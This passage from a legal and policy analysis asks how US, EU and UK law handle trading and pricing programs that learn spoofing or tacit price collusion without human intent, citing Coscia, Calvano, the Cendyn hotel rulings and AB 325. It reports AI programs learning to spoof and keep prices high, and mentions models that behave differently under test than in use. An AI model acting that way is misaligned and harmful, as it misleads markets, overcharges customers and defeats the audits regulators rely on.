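An investigator with a firm's prompts, code and trading records might prove what its program did and still find nobody who intended it. Coscia's conviction rested partly on what he had asked his programmer to build. If a program learns to spoof from a profit objective alone, there is no such request. This is a serious gap in US law because most manipulation offences require proof of a state of mind and price-fixing requires an agreement.

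### What a US prosecutor would have to prove

| US rule | State of mind | If a program learned the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on spoofing in futures | Intent to cancel the order when placing it | Perhaps nobody knew the program would place such orders |
| Ban on manipulating commodity prices | Intent to create an artificial price | Perhaps nobody wanted the price to move |
| Ban on disorderly trading at the close in futures | Intent or recklessness | Staff may have been reckless in letting the program trade then |
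| Fraud rules for securities and commodities | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Depends on which warnings staff ignored |

Recklessness here means, roughly, ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

US courts treat the knowledge and intentions of employees acting in the course of their work as the company's own. A program is not an employee or a legal person, so it has no intent for a court to attribute to the company.

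Suppose a firm deploys a program like Byrd's, which learned a profitable sequence of placing and cancelling orders. On the first day, nobody at the firm intends to spoof. A week later, a compliance officer notices that the program cancels nearly all its large orders and warns the head of trading, who leaves it running. Prosecutors can now show that the head of trading knew what the orders were for. A charge based on recklessness might also cover the first week, if the firm had skipped an obvious test. But a firm that monitors its program less closely gives prosecutors less evidence of intent, at least until its failure to monitor becomes reckless.

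An expert could examine the program for something that resembles intent. With a trained Q-learning program, for example, the expert could simulate what happens after each large order. If the program almost always cancels the order before anyone can accept it, the order works like one of Coscia's decoys. That would be good evidence of the order's function, but the offence depends on what a person intended the order to do.

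US regulators have other options that don't require proof of intent. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls. The SEC could bring a similar case over spoofing that an algorithm had learned, but the charge would be poor supervision rather than manipulation.

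### Market abuse rules in the EU and UK

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in amended form after Brexit, focuses more on effects. Under Article 12, a trade or order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an artificial price. This part of the definition does not mention intent. The article also specifically treats orders from algorithmic and high-frequency strategies as manipulative if they produce such effects by disrupting the trading system, making genuine orders harder to identify, or creating a misleading signal.

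A regulator could act against a firm whose program had learned to spoof, even if it found nobody who had planned the spoofing. The firm could defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator accepts. The firm's lack of intent could still reduce the penalty, because regulators must consider how responsible it was. EU law requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional, and the UK's criminal offences also depend on what the defendant intended or knew.

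A test based on effects is difficult to apply because honest orders can also mislead people. A market maker may cancel a hundred offers when news breaks, and traders who had relied on those offers will have misjudged supply. Without evidence of intent, a regulator has to distinguish this from spoofing by the pattern of orders. The comparisons used against Coscia, such as how often he cancelled large orders compared with small ones, would still help.

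EU rules that took effect in 2018, and their UK counterparts, also impose duties on firms before anything goes wrong. Firms must test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time, watch for signs of manipulation and review their systems every year. They must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders.

These duties suit fixed programs better than ones that keep learning. A firm must test again after a substantial update, but a learning program may change slightly every day without anyone deciding to update it. Tests on recorded prices can also miss manipulation.

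### Why high prices without an agreement are usually lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), Judge Theodore McKee listed the phrases courts use to describe one, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement can be unspoken, and plaintiffs can prove it with circumstantial evidence. But competitors do not form an agreement merely by watching each other and independently charging the same price.

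Calvano's simulated sellers would probably escape liability under this test. Each program sets its own firm's price, and neither owner has communicated with the other. Even proof that the programs punish price cuts would not show that the owners had agreed to anything.

Owners who discovered the conduct would not necessarily be liable either. A head of trading who knowingly leaves a spoofing program running may be committing an offence, but a shopkeeper who discovers that her pricing program avoids undercutting a rival can usually leave it running, because she could lawfully make the same decision herself.

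### Eturas and what a firm must know

EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In January 2016 the EU Court of Justice considered how the ban applied to Lithuanian travel agencies that used the Eturas booking platform. The platform's administrator had messaged the agencies about a cap on discounts, and the software then limited discounts to 3%.

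The Court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, agencies could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing themselves or reporting the matter to the authorities. Systematically giving larger discounts could also count as evidence against it. But because of the presumption of innocence, sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency knew about it. Other evidence was needed, and each agency had to be able to challenge it.

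Under Eturas, which is still good law, a firm takes a risk if it stays silent once it knows that shared software restricts competition. The ruling is less useful against two separate programs that learn to keep prices high, because the firms receive no message they could reject, and perhaps nobody knows what the programs are doing.

### Two US rulings on the same hotel software

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn, whose software recommended room prices. The guests said that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. The guests had also alleged that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software, but dropped that claim on appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore had to decide only whether the hotels' separate licences for the software restrained trade.

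In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Las Vegas hotels' licences for Cendyn's pricing software did not unlawfully restrain trade. Judge Carlos Bea wrote in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (FindLaw) that the disputed agreement must cause an anticompetitive restraint in the relevant market, which here was rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. The licences required hotels to pay for the software but left them free to set their prices. Bea compared this to several hotels hiring the same market researcher, who might help each charge more without making any of them less keen to win customers.

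The comparison depends on how the software uses the data. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential information to advise another, and Bea noted that such sharing might change the analysis. He also did not decide whether a hotel restrains trade by binding itself to follow a supplier's prices.

The American Antitrust Institute requested a rehearing, arguing in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree such software can raise prices. The court denied the rehearing that December, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Arcieri's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

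Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit over Cendyn's software in Atlantic City. These guests did allege that the software combined competing hotels' confidential data. They also alleged that Cendyn told hotels to override its prices only in "need and extreme circumstances", scored them on how often they did so, and encouraged them to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The guests also relied on price data, alleging that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because US consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same period. But the court only had to decide whether the allegations made an agreement plausible, and it held that they did. In October 2026 it refused to reconsider, as Santoni (2026) reported in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*.

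The Las Vegas and Atlantic City rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the cases themselves differed. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important difference. The Las Vegas guests had also dropped their claim of an agreement between hotels, while the Atlantic City guests had not.

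The Atlantic City hotels argued that a conspiracy was unlikely because they had adopted the software over a 14-year period. McKee answered that collusion could begin long after adoption, because AI tools adapt as competitors add data. His answer helps plaintiffs explain the timing, but they still have to prove that the hotels agreed.

### California and New York change the test

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The data need not be confidential. Using or distributing such an algorithm is unlawful in either of two circumstances:

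- it is part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade
- the person using or distributing it coerces someone else to adopt its recommended price or commercial term

Coercion does not require an agreement between competitors, but the section does not define the term. It is unclear, for example, whether scoring hotels on how often they override a recommendation would count as coercion.

AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit, because plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action (Paul, Weiss, *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*). More of them should therefore get far enough to demand emails, code and training records. A companion law raised the maximum corporate criminal fine to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

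Paul, Weiss notes that a company's proprietary pricing tool falls outside the new rules. The rules would therefore not apply to two firms whose separate programs learned to keep prices high. If both firms had bought the same program, it could count as a common pricing algorithm, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but comes closer to banning a type of software. It applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on those recommendations, and bars suppliers from knowingly or recklessly using the software to facilitate an agreement not to compete. Knowledge still matters, but a case against a landlord can focus on how she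 used the software instead of what she said to other landlords. RealPage challenged the law in federal court as a restriction on speech.

### The UK regulator on agentic collusion

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) acknowledged that advanced AI systems told to maximise profits may learn to coordinate "even without human intent to collude". A separate CMA paper on AI agents discusses competing firms' agents interacting in ways that weaken competition, which Mondaq calls agentic collusion.

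The UK's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies only if firms have an agreement or concerted practice. Where they do not, the CMA can open a market investigation, which examines why competition works badly and does not require evidence of wrongdoing. The CMA can then impose remedies, including ordering a company to sell part of its business. Market investigations are the clearest existing answer to learned collusion in the UK. But they address future competition rather than punishing past conduct, so a firm that faces no other penalty could keep the profits it made before the investigation ended.

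The CMA also offers leniency to firms that confess and up to £250,000 to people who report cartels. Both work best when somebody knows about the collusion. The CMA's advice to businesses is more useful for conduct that an algorithm has learned. It suggests that firms using language models for pricing consider testing how different prompts affect the model and adding explicit instructions against collusion.

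In February 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a data provider, according to Mondaq. As in the RealPage case, the suspicion is about information the competitors shared rather than behavior their programs learned.

### Whether existing law is enough because firms answer for their tools

A firm that chooses a tool, profits from it and can switch it off has little excuse for blaming it. Regulators have taken this view for years. In 2020 the Dutch competition authority said existing law allowed it to scrutinise both rule-based and self-learning pricing algorithms, according to Mondaq. The CMA takes a similar position on AI agents in consumer law. TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks* summarises that position as "delegating decisions to software does not delegate legal accountability". In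 October 2026 the CMA and three other UK regulators issued a joint statement on how existing laws apply to personal AI agents, according to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*.

A firm is responsible for its program's actions, but it is liable only if those actions are unlawful. If a learned program's orders mislead the market, treating them as the firm's own may be enough for liability under the EU's civil rules. It is not enough under the US spoofing law, which requires an intent that no one had. In a pricing case, it shows only that two firms each chose a high price, which is usually lawful.

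US antitrust agencies have tried to broaden what counts as an agreement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that a supplier can invite competitors to act together and that competitors can accept by signing up for its software, even if they never deal with each other directly. That theory could cover competitors who use the same software, but not firms that use independent programs when nobody has issued an invitation.

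Supporters of existing law can reply that nobody has yet proved a learning program manipulated or colluded in a real market and escaped punishment because no person intended it. Breeden is less confident that existing law will remain sufficient. In June 2026 she said that financial regulation was "not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that having a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic.

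### Liability for outcomes

Lawmakers could make a firm liable for the harm its program causes, regardless of intent. The firm would then have a reason to look for misconduct and to include the expected penalties in the program's objective. The EU's and UK's civil rules on market manipulation already largely work this way.

It is much harder to apply to prices, because a court would have to estimate the price that competition would have produced. In Calvano's simulated market, the competitive price is 1.473 if each firm's cost is 1, but about 1.563 if it is 1.1. A court that mistook costs of 1.1 for costs of 1 would conclude that two fully competitive firms had moved a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. A firm may also be unable to prevent the harm alone, because its rival's program also affects the price.

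A compromise would be to hold firms liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. This would protect a firm that tested its program properly, but customers would bear the loss whenever a careful firm's program still kept prices high.

### Audits of objectives and training

An audit could show regulators, before anyone is harmed, that a trading program's reward includes profits on options whose value it can influence, or that it trained in a simulated market it could manipulate.

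A harmful program can have an ordinary objective. An auditor examining the programs that Calvano and colleagues studied would find nothing unusual in their design, since each maximised its own firm's profit and remembered the last prices. Testing a program's behaviour might reveal more, but the result depends on its rivals, as Calvano and colleagues found when they paired trained programs with new ones. A regulator might therefore have to test competitors' programs together, and firms would want strong assurances that their rivals would not learn from the results.

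With language models, the firm that writes the prompt may know little about how the developer trained the model. Breeden also noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life, so a model that passes an audit could still misbehave in use.

### Market-wide kill switches and public objectives

A firm's kill function stops only its own orders. In June 2026, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Regulators could use such a switch whatever anyone had intended, and before they understood what had gone wrong.

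Halting trading would do little about subtler misconduct. Coscia often made less than $100 at a time, and programs that keep spreads slightly too wide may never cause a sudden price movement. A halt also hurts people who urgently need to trade, and the prospect of one can make others rush to sell before it happens. China suspended its new market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, within a week of introducing it, after regulators concluded that it had this effect. A halt aimed only at AI might stop programs that are providing liquidity.

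Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Byrd reduced apparent spoofing by changing the rewards, but he had a detector to score it. A program meant to protect financial stability would need a similar measure of it, and the program's owner might earn less than competitors who omitted that goal.

Breeden said the Bank of England's simulations of trading agents could also explore both ideas. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the tests focus on herding.

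### Bans on certain designs

A ban on an algorithm's design can be easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging its effects. An early version of California's AB 325 would have prohibited pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, whether or not anyone agreed to collude. Lawmakers dropped this provision, which suggests, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), that they were wary of a broad law that could discourage innovation. The proposed RealPage settlement would restrict the use of such data, but only for that company.

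That ban would not affect programs that learn from public prices. Lawmakers could go further and prohibit programs from remembering or responding to rivals' prices, since Calvano's programs earned little extra profit without memory. But other simulated programs kept prices high even without memory. This prohibition could also reduce competition, because a program that cannot respond to a rival's price cannot undercut it.
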